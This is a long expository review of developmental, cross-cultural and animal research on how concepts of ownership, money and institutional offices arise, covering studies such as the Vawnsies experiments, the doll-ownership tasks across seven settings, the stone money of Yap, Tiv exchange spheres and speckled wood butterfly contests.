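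Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, taught infants a simple game and found that they corrected people who played it differently. This suggests that children want to correct others before they have learned the words for rules. But an infant that age may see the game only as something she and her partner do together, and not yet as having rules for everybody who plays.

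## When do children see that money and offices depend on acceptance?

A child can correct another player without knowing what would happen to the game if everybody lost interest in it. Psychologists test whether children understand acceptance by describing a community that changes its mind and asking the children what else has changed.

### Coins, shops and banks

From the 1980s, psychologists such as Anna Emilia Berti and Anna Silvia Bombi interviewed children about simpler questions: what money is for, how much it is worth and where adults get it. According to *The Effects of Activating the Money Concept on Perseverance and the Preference for Delayed Gratification in Children*, four- and five-year-olds know that people use money in shops, but they think one coin buys one thing and treat shopping as a kind of ritual.

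King, Emery and colleagues (2025) review later research in *The Development of Socioeconomic Cognition in Childhood*. Preschoolers may say that 100 pennies are worth more than a dollar because there are more of them, or that a nickel is worth more than a dime because it is bigger. They may also think that an adult who runs out of money can just ask the bank for more. In elementary school, children learn to read prices and count out the right coins, and they learn that money also passes between employers and workers, and between lenders and borrowers. By adolescence they can explain what profit is.

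A four-year-old who hands over a coin because that is what people do in shops is only conforming, and a ten-year-old who counts out the correct change may understand no better why the shop accepts coins. *Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child*, an early study of how children's idea of money grows, tested whether children could name coins, say which money was worth more and make change, all of which a child could do while believing that a coin's value is in its metal.

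King and colleagues report that Indian and Brazilian children who work in markets are typically better at applied arithmetic problems than children of the same age who learn arithmetic at school. The finding is about arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether young traders also realize sooner that money depends on other people accepting it.

Nearly all this research concerns coins and notes, and it is still unclear whether children learn about electronic money in the same way. Paying by phone might help them see that money is not a kind of object, but it might also hide the exchange, since a child at the checkout no longer sees cash change hands.

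### If everyone stopped using dollars

Alexander Noyes, Frank Keil and Yarrow Dunham (2018) asked children about acceptance more directly. They described communities that had stopped using certain tools, such as hammers, or institutional objects, such as money, and asked whether the objects would still work.

A dollar bill can buy things only if people accept it, while a hammer can drive nails whether or not anyone else uses hammers. The Yale Daily News reported that young children thought the dollar would still be useful if nobody in the United States used it anymore. Noyes told the paper that children do not firmly grasp this difference between money and tools until they are eight or nine.

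Long familiarity with dollars cannot fully explain the mistake, because young children also thought that people could keep buying things with an unfamiliar currency after a community had abandoned it. In a later paper, *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham (2019) suggest that young children may assume that money, like a hammer, works because of some physical property.

### The friendship officiator

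*Institutional Actors* extends the question from objects to offices. In the first of its two studies, 120 children aged 4 to 11 heard about the Vawnsies, who live on an imaginary island. Some Vawnsies have jobs that involve ordinary acts, such as healing the sick, building furniture and growing food, while others have jobs that involve institutional acts, such as making rules, starting meetings and setting punishments. One day, all the Vawnsies decide that different people hold a job, and from then on they use only the new people for it. The experimenter then asked whether one of the old job holders could still do the same thing if she wanted to.

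The word "can" was ambiguous. Even among the oldest children, half the answers were that someone who had lost the job of healer, builder or grower could no longer do the work, but these children probably meant that she would not be allowed to.

In the second study, with another 90 children aged four to nine, Noyes and colleagues therefore asked whether the act would still have its usual result. They also matched the acts more closely. On the island, two Vawnsies who want to be best friends hold a ceremony, and everyone accepts them as best friends once an officiator has given a long speech. In the matching story, the job is to make people laugh by telling jokes at the ceremony. After the islanders replaced the people in each job, the experimenter asked whether a speech by a former officiator would still make two Vawnsies count as best friends, and whether a joke by a former joke-teller would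 still make people laugh.

In another pair, someone either signed a special paper so that people could trade it for money or checked under a microscope whether the paper was real. In the last pair, someone kicked a ball into a tree, either to score a point in a game or to knock down fruit.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which children said that the act would no longer be possible (first study) or would no longer have its result (second study).

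| Age | Institutional act, first study | Ordinary act, first study | Institutional act, second study | Ordinary act, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 26 | 19 | 32 | 28 |
| 6–7 | 62 | 42 | 41 | 16 |
| 8–9 | 82 | 49 | 77 | 8 |
| 10–11 | 84 | 50 | not tested | not tested |

With the clearer question, most eight- and nine-year-olds realized that the old joke-teller would still be funny but that the old officiator's speech would no longer make anyone best friends. Four- and five-year-olds usually thought that both would work as before. Children of the same age differed a good deal. Of the 30 eight- and nine-year-olds in the second study, 20 gave the adult pattern of answers on at least two-thirds of the trials, but eight said that nearly everything would still work.

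The task doesn't quite test whether children understand that a status would end if people stopped accepting it. On the island, the office of officiator remains and only its holders change. A child could answer correctly by knowing that the job now belongs to somebody else, without realizing that the job would not exist if the islanders gave up the ceremony. The 2018 question about dollars comes closer to testing this, because the whole community in that question abandons the practice.

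The two experiments also can't show whether children think an office depends on what people recognize or on what they do. Searle and the equilibrium theorists disagree on this point. The Vawnsies both decide who holds a job and stop using the people who held it before, so a child could be responding to either change.

### Can a decision make "this is mine" true?

Agreeing that a truck is Anna's can make it hers, but pretending that a block is a phone does not make it one. Kalish, Weissman and Bernstein (2000) tested whether children see this difference in *Taking Decisions Seriously*. In their first experiment, 30 three- and four-year-olds recognized that a new convention would change how people behaved, but generally did not understand how it might change what people thought. In the second, 53 children aged three, five and seven judged whether statements about conventions and pretenses were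 true. Three- and five-year-olds often confused the two, while seven-year-olds consistently judged that a convention changes reality and a pretense does not.

A three-year-old may therefore expect everyone to leave the truck to Anna after the decision, without understanding that the sentence "this is Anna's" has become true. That expectation is enough for the child to behave correctly around the truck, and perhaps to defend it.

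Kalish and colleagues connect the difficulty to how children think about minds. Young children seem to assume that facts shape beliefs but not the reverse. For example, people who look in the garden believe a dog is there because it is. With a convention, people's attitudes produce the fact. In a third experiment, 42 of the three- and five-year-olds also did tasks such as the false-belief task, which tests whether a child knows that someone can believe something untrue. They generally did about as well on these as on matching questions about conventions. But most children pass false-belief tasks by about age five, some three years before they answer correctly about dollars, so learning about beliefs can be only part of what they need.

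### Turning a police officer into a judge

Noyes, Dunham and Keil, in *Subjectivity and Social Constitution* (2022), asked 90 children aged four to nine whether a police officer could become a judge, a hammer a screwdriver, or a turtle a frog, if everyone decided on the change. The youngest children usually said no in all three cases. From about age seven, children accepted the change more often than not for institutional cases such as the police officer, but still rejected it for animals.

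In the warm-up, the experimenter said that everyone had decided children could wear pajamas to school every day. Only half of the children agreed that this would make it okay, whereas most four-year-olds in Turiel's interviews had accepted that a school authority could permit such things. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently. Perhaps young children think a principal has this power but do not yet think that everyone together has it.

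In another study in the same paper, children aged five to ten heard that the islanders put police officers and judges in a single category. When asked whether the islanders were "maybe right", the children tended to say no, and this did not change with age. So even five-year-olds treat a status as something people can be wrong about, well before they know that it depends on people. They grasp the first part of Searle's idea that a claim about money can be objectively true although money exists only because of minds.

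Adults do not always give the expected answer either. In a further study with many more examples, they said in only about 70 percent of cases that the islanders' decision would turn one role or institutional object into another.

### Shells, cigarettes and dead banknotes

Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, looked more closely at how adults classify money. In the first of four studies, conducted as an online survey, 195 people read about "post-America", where a viral outbreak has destroyed the government and the banks. The survivors trade with cigarettes and later switch to shells, or the reverse, depending on the version. Participants rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree).

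They rated shells and cigarettes 4.5 on average when people traded with them and 1.6 when people did not. Old dollar bills averaged 3.75, but the ratings were sharply split, with 37 percent at 6 and 28 percent at 1.

To test whether familiarity with dollars explained the results, Guala and colleagues repeated the study with an invented island currency, shown as a picture of an X-shaped ingot. They found the same split. Across the two studies, about 40 percent of participants went only by an object's current standing, and 25 percent only by whether its makers had meant it to be money. Another 30 percent accepted either criterion. In the second study, neither training in economics nor age, income or politics predicted the answers.

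The participants overwhelmingly agreed that old dollars no longer counted as money in post-America, and they knew that nobody there would take the notes. Many still called the notes money because that is what they had been made to be, much as a broken broom is still a broom. This may not be a mistake, and if it is, it differs from a five-year-old's, because young children expected the abandoned bills to keep working as money.

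A third study separated three things that usually go together: whether an object's makers meant it as money, whether people trade with it, and whether local norms and the government recognize it as a means of payment. A one-cent euro coin, for example, has official recognition, but people seldom pay with it. Prisoners may trade with cigarettes even though these have no official recognition. The table gives the average answer to "Are these objects money?", from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes).

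| What is true of the object | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Only its makers' purpose | 3.1 |
| Only current use | 3.2 |
| Only recognition | 3.9 |
| Purpose and use | 4.2 |
| Purpose and recognition | 5.1 |
| Use and recognition | 5.2 |

Recognition mattered most, and was the only one of the three that raised the average above the midpoint of 3.5 by itself. But participants fell into two groups, and for the smaller one, 42 percent of the sample, use in trade was enough. This split resembles the disagreement among philosophers but does not settle it, because on Guala's theory a whole society can be wrong about what money is.

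In the last study, people listed properties of money. The most common answers were that people exchange it, that it is paper, that it is valuable and that it is green. Other participants rated exchange and value as more central to money than color or material. They also tended to explain exchange and value by the community's rules and practices, and color and material by what the makers had decided. So adults, like children, often think first of what money looks like, but they can also think of it in terms of exchange and value when these conflict with its appearance.

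### From three to eight

At about three, children protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game, but they do not reliably see that money and offices depend on collective acceptance until about eight. For some five years, they can therefore treat conventions as binding without understanding this dependence. This rarely causes them problems in ordinary life because money and offices seldom lapse, but a five-year-old who tried to spend a withdrawn banknote would have it refused.

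Part of the gap may come from the tests. To protest, a child only has to notice something wrong in front of her, but to answer a question about the Vawnsies, she has to follow a story about strangers, remember what changed and work out the consequences. Noyes and colleagues concede that their task demands a lot of attention, memory and language. But the children first had to point out which people the islanders used now and which they had used before, so they had followed the change itself.

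Young children also tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. In the officiator study, "yes, it will still work" was the wrong answer for institutional acts, so this habit alone could have produced the youngest children's errors. But it cannot explain why the youngest children in the police officer study usually said no when the right answer was yes. In both studies, the youngest children answered as though people's decisions made no difference.

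The ambiguity of "can" explains even less. If four-year-olds had taken "can she still make up the punishment?" to mean "is she allowed to?", they would probably have often said no, but they mostly said yes. They also gave much the same answers in the second study, which left out the word. The ambiguity mainly distorted older children's answers about ordinary acts.

Lack of experience is a better candidate. Noyes told the Yale Daily News that children generally don't see money, passports or borders being created, and so have trouble understanding where the value of such things comes from. This fits with the five-year-olds' willingness to change the rules of a game they had just invented, since they had seen those rules being made.

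In *Institutional Actors*, though, Noyes and colleagues doubt that a lack of knowledge holds children back. Preschoolers already know that rules apply in some communities and not in others. They also think a person joins a group when he and the group both recognize him as a member. But they seem to lack a way of putting these ideas together. Noyes and colleagues speculate that children undergo conceptual change, acquiring a new kind of explanation that they can apply to any institution, including unfamiliar ones.

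Two results from the second study support this idea. Children of each age did about equally well on the ceremony, the signed paper and the ball game, whereas they should have understood familiar institutions first if they learned about them one at a time. Individual children were also consistent. Among the six- and seven-year-olds, 12 of 30 said on every trial that the act would still work, and five got every trial right. Guessing would produce one of these two patterns in only about one child in 32. Few of these children seem to have partly grasped the idea, although one would expect partial understanding if it came gradually.

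Neither pattern is decisive. With 30 children in each age group, a percentage for a single act could be off by about 15 points by chance, enough to hide a real advantage for familiar institutions. And since the researchers tested each child only once, they could not observe changes in any child's understanding. They propose a further test with six- and seven-year-olds. If the change is conceptual, children who are good at holding several ideas in mind and suppressing their first answer should often understand first. If children are instead collecting facts, verbal ability should better predict who understands first.

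Experience could also trigger the conceptual change. An experimenter could let five-year-olds invent a currency of bottle caps, trade with it for a week and then agree to abandon it. Some children might see at once that the caps had become worthless but still think that dollars would buy things after everyone had abandoned them. These children would understand the idea for caps but be unable to extend it to dollars. If children understood that the dollars would be worthless too, experience was probably what they had lacked.

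Four- and five-year-olds had not learned from playing games what a point depends on. They said on only 27 percent of trials that a replaced player's kick would fail to score, compared with 40 percent for the signed paper. Children might have been expected to understand points before money, because they enforce the rules of games at three and *Play, Games, and the Development of Collective Intentionality* (2007) treats a banknote and a chess queen as the same kind of thing.

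Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that people have an intuitive ability, which emerges early in development, to interpret social life in terms of roles and their rules. This can be reconciled with the findings that Dunham helped to produce, because using a role to predict behavior is easier than knowing why the role exists. Four-year-olds can expect a teacher to start the lesson and a bus driver to take the fares, even if they have never wondered what makes someone a teacher.

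The evidence for any precise age is still thin. Dunham (2026), in *The emergence of "institutional" cognition*, calls empirical work on how people think about things like money and borders sparse. The children in *Institutional Actors* came from two elementary schools, one in Massachusetts and one in Connecticut. King and colleagues note that American research on how children think about money and wealth often overrepresents white children from middle- and upper-income families. Some American children therefore understand that money and offices depend on acceptance at roughly age eight, but children who grow up among other institutions may understand it earlier or later.

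## How much do these concepts vary across societies?

Children who grow up with shops, banks and title deeds may think about money and ownership differently from children who grow up without them. These differences can be of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A society may lack a concept altogether, as every society lacked checkmate before somebody invented chess, or it may have the concept but attach unfamiliar rules to it. For example, two villages can both have landowners although only one of them allows land to be sold. Someone who moves between these villages has to learn a new rule, but someone who has never met the idea of an owner has much more to learn.

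A society has at least a minimal concept of ownership if its members recognize that one person can have a claim to a thing that someone else is holding. The concept's further content includes how people acquire such claims, what the claims let them do and which things they cover.

### Two dolls and a toy

In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) compared 84 three-year-olds and 92 five-year-olds from seven settings. The children came from a middle-class and a poor group in Atlanta, a daycare run by the Communist Party in Shanghai, an island village in Vanuatu, a private daycare and a slum in Rio de Janeiro, and the streets of Recife in Brazil, where they lived.

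Each child watched two identical dolls go for a walk, find a toy and fight over it, shouting "This is mine!" Most of the stories gave a reason to favor one of the dolls. In one story, one doll had spent all day building and painting the toy, while the other only liked to play with toys. The experimenter then asked whose toy it was. The table shows how often children named the doll in the left-hand column, with all ages and places combined.

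| Doll | Children who named it the owner (%) |
|---|---|
| Had made the toy | 84 |
| Had seen the toy from its bed every morning | 76 |
| Had no toys, while the other had many | 66 |
| Sat on the left, in a story that gave no reason | 53 |
| Grabbed the toy first, after the other had spotted it | 48 |

Most five-year-olds in every place favored the maker, from 79 percent in Vanuatu to 100 percent in the private daycare in Rio. But the groups were small. Vanuatu's 79 percent was 11 of 14 children, and the results there and in the two poorer Brazilian groups fell just short of statistical significance. Among three-year-olds, only those in Shanghai and middle-class Atlanta clearly did better than guessing. The agreement therefore appears late enough that children could have learned to favor the maker from the people around them.

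The maker in the story had also had the toy first and knew it best, as Rochat and colleagues point out, so children had three reasons to favor the same doll. Nobody else had a claim to the materials, either. When somebody else does, children from different countries disagree. *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one character picked up a blank sheet of paper and another drew on it. Most British four-year-olds gave the paper to the one who drew, but Chinese and Japanese four-year-olds favored neither. In another experiment, Argentine children aged four to eight sided with the first possessor over the maker.

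The answer can also change with age within one city. Li and colleagues told children in Kunming, in southwest China, about a girl who found a shell and another who made it into a whistle. Three-year-olds gave the whistle to the finder, and five- and six-year-olds gave it to the maker. No age group gave the shell to a girl who had only played with it. Children in many places seem to agree that making a thing gives someone some claim to it, but they differ on how strong that claim is against an earlier one.

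The Vanuatu results also show how easily researchers can misread behavior in an unfamiliar place. Each story had a second version in which the toy could be pulled apart into equal halves. Rochat and colleagues expected the Vanuatu children, who live in a small communal village, to split it most readily, but they almost never did. The Shanghai children split it most often. Local people in Vanuatu explained that a child there would not dare to pull apart something an adult had provided. The children were probably following a rule about how to treat adults rather than expressing a view about fair shares.

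### Who had the ball first?

Rochat and colleagues predicted that having touched a thing first would be the most universal claim to it, since even hermit crabs fight over who holds a shell. Their results did not support this, but their story was ambiguous because one doll saw the toy first and the other grabbed it first. Li and colleagues used a clearer story, in which one girl discovered a shell and the other only wanted it too. They tested 120 children aged three to six, and every age group favored the discoverer.

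Stronger evidence of variation comes from the Kikuyu, the largest ethnic group in Kenya. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, showed silent videos to 112 rural Kikuyu children aged five to nine and 24 five-year-olds in Leipzig. In the videos, two women played in turn with a ball or a necklace, which ended up on the ground between them. The children then pointed to the woman they thought owned it. Their answers did not depend on whether the first woman put the object down, offered it or gave it up on request.

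Only 14 percent of the Kikuyu five-year-olds chose the first woman in at least five of the six videos, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. By age nine, the figure rose to 50 percent, close to the 54 percent of German five-year-olds. The younger Kikuyu children remembered who had the ball first but did not conclude that she was the owner. When the researchers showed the videos to 20 of the five-year-olds five months later and asked who had had the ball first, the children were right 81 percent of the time.

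The difference between the two countries is less certain than these percentages suggest, because it rests on about two dozen five-year-olds from each. Even the German children as a group were barely above chance, and neither group was above chance with necklaces.

*Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared* (2024) found a similar gap among 79 children, seven years old on average, from the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Like Western children, they inferred that a person owned something if she controlled who could use it or if it lay on her land, and they distinguished manufactured objects from natural ones. They did not infer ownership from seeing who had an object first. But when one person pursued something and another got it before him, they judged that it belonged to the one who got it, as most people do with Beth's butterfly.

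The Dani children therefore thought that getting something first can make it yours, but they did not treat the first person they saw with an object as its probable owner. Treating that person as the owner requires a guess about the past, and the accuracy of that guess depends on local habits, whereas the idea that getting something first can make it yours is a rule about how people come to own things. Kikuyu children in the villages near Mount Kenya share clothes with their brothers and sisters and have few toys, mostly homemade ones. When a household shares things this way, seeing a woman with a ball is little evidence of who owns it. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest instead that children with few possessions get less practice in controlling things. On either explanation, the children could have the concept of an owner and still answer differently from children in Leipzig.

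### When the owner is out of the room

A child may know who owns something and still take it. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) studied 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. They gave pairs of children a shared apparatus with resources on each side. They established ownership by assigning each child a side and marking the items with colors, without telling the children a story about gifts or makers.

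Most children took only their own things while the partner was present. When the partner was absent, some children in every society still left the partner's share alone, but the number who did varied considerably between societies.

An absent partner can't object to a theft, so children who held back anyway may have treated her claim as binding, though they may also have worried about the adults running the experiment. Taking her things didn't show that the other children lacked the concept of property, because most of them would have had to know whose things were whose to behave so differently when the owner was watching.

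Older children might have differed more. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that differences between societies in how generously children share begin to grow at around age 7 to 10. In one experiment it describes, German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wanted, so they knew a stricter norm than the one they followed by choice. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children in different societies also have different norms of fairness by the age of nine.

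### Sorting by color or by shape

Western three-year-olds correct a puppet that plays a game wrongly. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) tested whether children elsewhere do this too. They studied 376 children aged five to eight from three cities (Leipzig, Pune in India and La Plata in Argentina) and five rural peoples: the Kikuyu and the livestock-herding Samburu in Kenya, the Quechua in Bolivia, the Wichí in Argentina, and the Hai||om in Namibia, who settled only recently after living as hunter-gatherers.

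Children learned from a video to sort wooden blocks onto two sticks, half of them by color and half by shape. A speaker of their own language told them that this was how to play the game. Each child then watched another child who had learned the same rule, and later one who had learned the other rule. Neither child knew that their rules differed, so the one playing seemed to the one watching to be breaking the rule.

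Across the eight societies, observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules conflicted. The estimated rate was higher in every society, though the difference in Leipzig was small enough to leave some doubt. The Hai||om intervened most, although Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected them to intervene least because hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian and tolerant of disobedient children. Observers in larger communities did not intervene more often.

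The style of correction differed more clearly. In the five rural societies, children mostly gave commands such as "No, don't do it", while city children appealed to the rule about as often as they gave commands. Hai||om children relied more on actions and gestures than on words. The rural children intervened at least as often as most of the city children, but a researcher who recorded only their words and applied the daxing experiments' standard for normative protest would have concluded that they cared less about the rule.

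Leipzig's low rate could have a similar explanation. Compared with Indian or Argentine adults, German adults consider it less appropriate to confront someone who breaks a norm and more appropriate to gossip or do nothing. Societies have norms about how to enforce norms, and a child may keep quiet because she has learned these too.

The interventions sometimes worked. In 20 of the 188 pairs, the player switched to the observer's rule. Observers in those pairs had intervened 22 times on average, compared with 9 times in the others.

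One weakness of the experiment is that every child watched the rule-following player first, so some may have grown bolder by the time they met the apparent rule-breaker. A child may also correct a playmate to be helpful or to spare him a scolding, and the researchers rarely heard children give reasons. Most importantly, the video taught the rule in words that presented it as a norm. The results therefore show that children in all eight societies enforce a rule once somebody has told them that this is how to play, but not that they would all invent a norm after watching a stranger push a snail shell, as German three-year-olds did.

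### Owners who may not refuse

Among many foragers, people who want food or tobacco ask for a share, and everybody expects whoever has it to hand it over. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson (1993), drawing largely on Aboriginal communities in Australia, called this "demand sharing". If a hunter cannot refuse meat to anyone who asks, it is unclear in what sense he owns it.

Some researchers conclude that the meat does not belong to the hunter. Nicholas Blurton Jones explained such sharing as "tolerated theft". A man who has eaten his fill gains little from more meat, while a hungry neighbor gains a lot and will fight harder for it, so the man lets the neighbor take it. This is the hawk-dove game again, except that the prize is worth more to whoever is hungrier. The explanation does not require a concept of an owner. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues (2001), in *Hadza Meat Sharing*, argue that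 among the Hadza of Tanzania a large carcass is in effect a public good, because the hunter has little control over who eats it.

Other evidence suggests that foragers do recognize owners. Peterson describes people who avoid demands by hiding what they have or denying that they have it. This is weak evidence, because they could do the same with any desirable thing, owned or not. Rules about arrows are better evidence. The anthropologist Lorna Marshall reported in the 1960s that among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a large animal belongs to the owner of the arrow that first struck it effectively. Men lend and give each other arrows, so the owner may have been nowhere near the hunt. He is responsible for starting the distribution of the meat, though he does not get to keep it. Tolerated theft cannot explain why a man who neither killed the animal nor holds the meat should have this role.

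The Hadza also have personal property. James Woodburn, who studied them from the 1950s, described men gambling for hours over metal-tipped arrows, knives and beads. Gambling like this depends on ownership, because the winner comes to own what belonged to the loser.

Demand sharing therefore changes what rights owners have but doesn't eliminate ownership, at least for arrows and knives. It is less clear whether anyone owns Hadza meat, and a society can have owners of some things but not others. Western preschoolers treat the person who can say no as the owner. A learner who defined ownership as the right to refuse would find no such right in a !Kung camp and conclude that nobody there owned the meat.

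### The stone at the bottom of the sea

The people of Yap, an island in the western Pacific, used to sail some 250 miles to Palau to quarry limestone disks for use as money. The largest were taller than a man, and usually stayed where they were when they changed owners. *The Island of Stone Money* (1910), by the American traveler and ethnographer William Henry Furness, tells the story of a family whose wealth was an enormous stone that no living person had seen. It had sunk in a storm on the way to Yap two or three generations earlier. The crew testified that the stone was very large and that the owner was not to blame for its loss, and people continued to accept that it belonged to the family.

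Furness heard this story from one islander, and the events happened too long ago for either man to have witnessed them. But its main point does not depend on the sunken stone, because stones on land also changed owners without being moved. People on Yap distinguished owning a stone from holding it as clearly as a bank does. The economist Milton Friedman compared the islanders to officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who, in the early 1930s, transferred gold to the Bank of France by putting it in separate drawers and labeling them.

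Furness also relates that the islanders ignored orders from their German rulers to repair the roads, until the government sent a man to paint black crosses on the most valuable stones to show that it had claimed them. The people then repaired the roads, and the government had the crosses erased. Friedman took this to show how much money depends on belief. It could equally show the effect of power, since the islanders had reason to repair the roads whether they thought the crosses had made them poor or merely feared what the Germans would do next.

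The stones are weaker evidence about money than about ownership. People gave them at marriages, to settle quarrels and to win allies, but did not ordinarily use them for everyday purchases. Stones of the same size could also differ in value. An Irish-American captain, David O'Keefe, began bringing stones from Palau by ship in the 1870s, and the islanders valued them less than those that canoe crews had risked their lives to fetch. The value of a dollar bill doesn't depend on who carried it, so in this respect a stone resembles a famous painting or a royal jewel as much as a coin.

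### What brass rods could buy

The Tiv of central Nigeria had objects that worked more like money, but only for certain purchases. *Some Principles of Exchange and Investment among the Tiv*, by the anthropologist Paul Bohannan (1955), divides their goods into three spheres. The first included yams, grain, chickens and tools; the second included cattle, slaves, white cloth and brass rods; and the third consisted of rights over people, above all women, whom men exchanged in marriage. People paid for cattle and slaves with brass rods, but they would not ordinarily have used the rods to buy yams.

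People treated trades within a sphere as morally neutral but judged trades between spheres. They admired a man who turned food into brass rods, and saw it as a misfortune when a man had to give up rods for food. This norm was regulative, like a speed limit, because a man who traded rods for yams had still bought the yams.

The Tiv used brass rods as a medium of exchange for cattle and slaves. They therefore had a concept that overlaps with the concept of money but applies in a narrower context. The idea that money can buy anything that is for sale is part of the concept in Connecticut but, according to Bohannan, was not part of it among the Tiv.

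Later historians doubted that the boundaries were so firm. Bohannan worked around 1950, more than twenty years after the British had abolished exchange marriage, so he had to reconstruct the older system partly from people's memories. David Dorward argued in *Precolonial Tiv Trade and Cloth Currency* (1976) that cloth was a more general currency than the three spheres allow. Jane Guyer placed the Tiv in *Marginal Gains* (2004) within a much larger trading region, where people regularly profited by converting one kind of good into another. If these critics are right, the Tiv idea of money was closer to a modern one, and Bohannan was partly recording the elders' view of how people ought to trade.

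Whichever account is correct, the Tiv learned to use coins within a generation or so, under a colonial government that demanded taxes in them. Elders complained that men could now get a wife for cash, which shows that the elders understood very well what the new money could do.

### How strong is the case for a universal core?

The best candidate for a universal core is the minimal concept of ownership. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including respect for other people's property. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he feared no one. Even this exception presupposes ownership, since it would not take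 courage to take something that belonged to nobody. The ethnographers did not mention property in every society, though, and these omissions are not evidence either way.

Enforcing the rules of a game is a second candidate, supported by evidence from eight societies. The idea that makers own what they make is a weaker candidate, because children disagree about it when somebody else has a claim to the material. Inferring ownership from who had a thing first is an even weaker candidate.

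Money and public offices are not universal. Many foragers traded without a general medium of exchange, and the Hadza had no chiefs or judges. But adults can learn a new concept of money when they already have a language and understand debts, ownership and trade, as the Tiv elders did.

The experiments with children are weaker evidence than the number of societies suggests, partly because the tasks presuppose some of the concept of ownership. The Kikuyu children heard a question that contained the word *mwene*, "owner", and had to point to one of two women. A child who thought the ball belonged to both women, or to nobody, could not say so. Rochat and colleagues accepted "both" and "neither" as answers, but they also began by asking whose toy it was.

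The societies are also not independent of one another. The Kikuyu children came from two schools that taught in English, and researchers recruited the rural children in the enforcement study with head teachers' consent. All the children live in countries with police, courts and shops, and at least some adults in each community work for wages. A Quechua child and a child from Pune might therefore agree because of their schooling. But schooling cannot explain the differences, and the younger Kikuyu children judged the videos differently from German children despite attending school.

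A concept can be universal without being inborn. Every society cooks, for example, but children have to learn how. A rule about who keeps what benefits players in the hawk-dove game, so people could have developed the concept of ownership independently in many places. If they did, other learners who face scarcity and harmful fights might develop it too.

These comparisons also leave out the understanding that American children reach last. None of the experiments asked children in Vanuatu, Papua or Kenya whether a person would still own her goat if everyone stopped recognizing it as hers. Some of these children may have better opportunities than children in Connecticut to learn the answer. Ohta (2021), in *Creating Mutual Recognition and Respect*, describes East African herders who have no law that firmly settles their rights to livestock. They argue over who owns an animal and who may use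 it, and keep negotiating until they agree. Ohta regards this uncertainty as a strength because each negotiation renews the recognition between the people involved. A child who sits through these arguments hears adults make claims, contest them and finally accept them, which a child whose parents hold a title deed seldom does. If American five-year-olds have difficulty because they lack this kind of experience, herders' children should realize at a younger age that the friendship officiator's speech no longer works.

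## What do animals and people without language acquire?

Herders' children may learn early that ownership depends on recognition, but they learn it by listening to adults argue. Searle thinks there would be no ownership without language. Studies of animals, and of people who grew up without a language they could perceive, can test this claim.

### Why Searle thinks a status needs symbols

In Searle's example, a dog cannot see a touchdown, but it can presumably think about a bone without a word for it, because it can see and smell the bone. A status has no look or smell, so Searle thinks that thinking about one requires a symbol.

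An animal could meet this requirement without grammar, as long as it had some way of marking a thing as having a status. Searle doubts that any animal can do this. In his view, the other members of a group give way to an alpha male with no idea that they owe it to him. He says that if some primates do have rights and duties, "so much the better for them", and admits that we know too little about primates to be sure.

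Searle later made language even more central, arguing that people create and maintain every status by representing it as already existing, much as a chairman ends a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". Several philosophers think this goes too far. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (Hindriks) argues that Searle overestimates the role of language. *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions* (Gouvea, 2024) finds that his older account, based on recognition, covers more cases than the new one. Colin McGinn, whom Tieffenbach quotes, objects that people might have money by regarding and using things as money, without ever saying so.

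If McGinn is right, a clever enough animal could have money too. To show that an animal has something like a status, researchers would need to see it respect a claim it could safely ignore, or defend another's claim.

### Who owns a patch of sunlight?

In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies watched speckled wood butterflies near Oxford. Males perched in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and waited for females. When a second male arrived, the two spiraled around each other for a few seconds, and then the resident returned to his perch.

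Davies netted residents, let newcomers settle, and then released the residents. In an interview (Sridhar 2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*), he recalls that the newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the resident had held it for hours. Captivity alone did not seem to explain the defeats, because males that Davies released onto an empty patch quickly took it over again.

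Later research made it unlikely that the butterflies were following the "holder keeps" rule from the ownership game, as they had appeared to be. According to *Game theory in biology*, when a resident left of his own accord and another male moved in, the earlier resident usually won the patch back. Males also persisted longer in contests if they had recently met females near the patch. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations and concluded that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that winning then helps them keep winning. Davies now thinks he accepted the idea of an arbitrary rule too quickly. Patches fell vacant so often that a long fight over one was not worthwhile.

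Another explanation involves no territorial fighting. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* proposes that a male "wins" because his opponent finds him unattractive as a possible mate and soon stops chasing him. This could explain why, in one experiment, males marked with a red dot beat males marked with a green one. Davies, who had marked his own butterflies in several colors, told Sridhar that he should have checked whether the colors affected the contests but never did.

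Owners usually win contests over territory, in butterflies and in many other animals. But if they win because they are more aggressive or more motivated, the species has no convention about ownership. An observer who recorded only which animal kept each patch could easily credit the animals with a rule they do not have.

### Holding and owning

Brosnan (2011), in *Property in Non-human Primates*, distinguishes possession, which lasts only while an animal physically controls a thing, from ownership, which continues after the animal lets go. She finds much evidence that primates respect possession but very little that they respect ownership. A chimpanzee can often keep its food even when the alpha male is nearby, but this may only be because it would fight hard for it.

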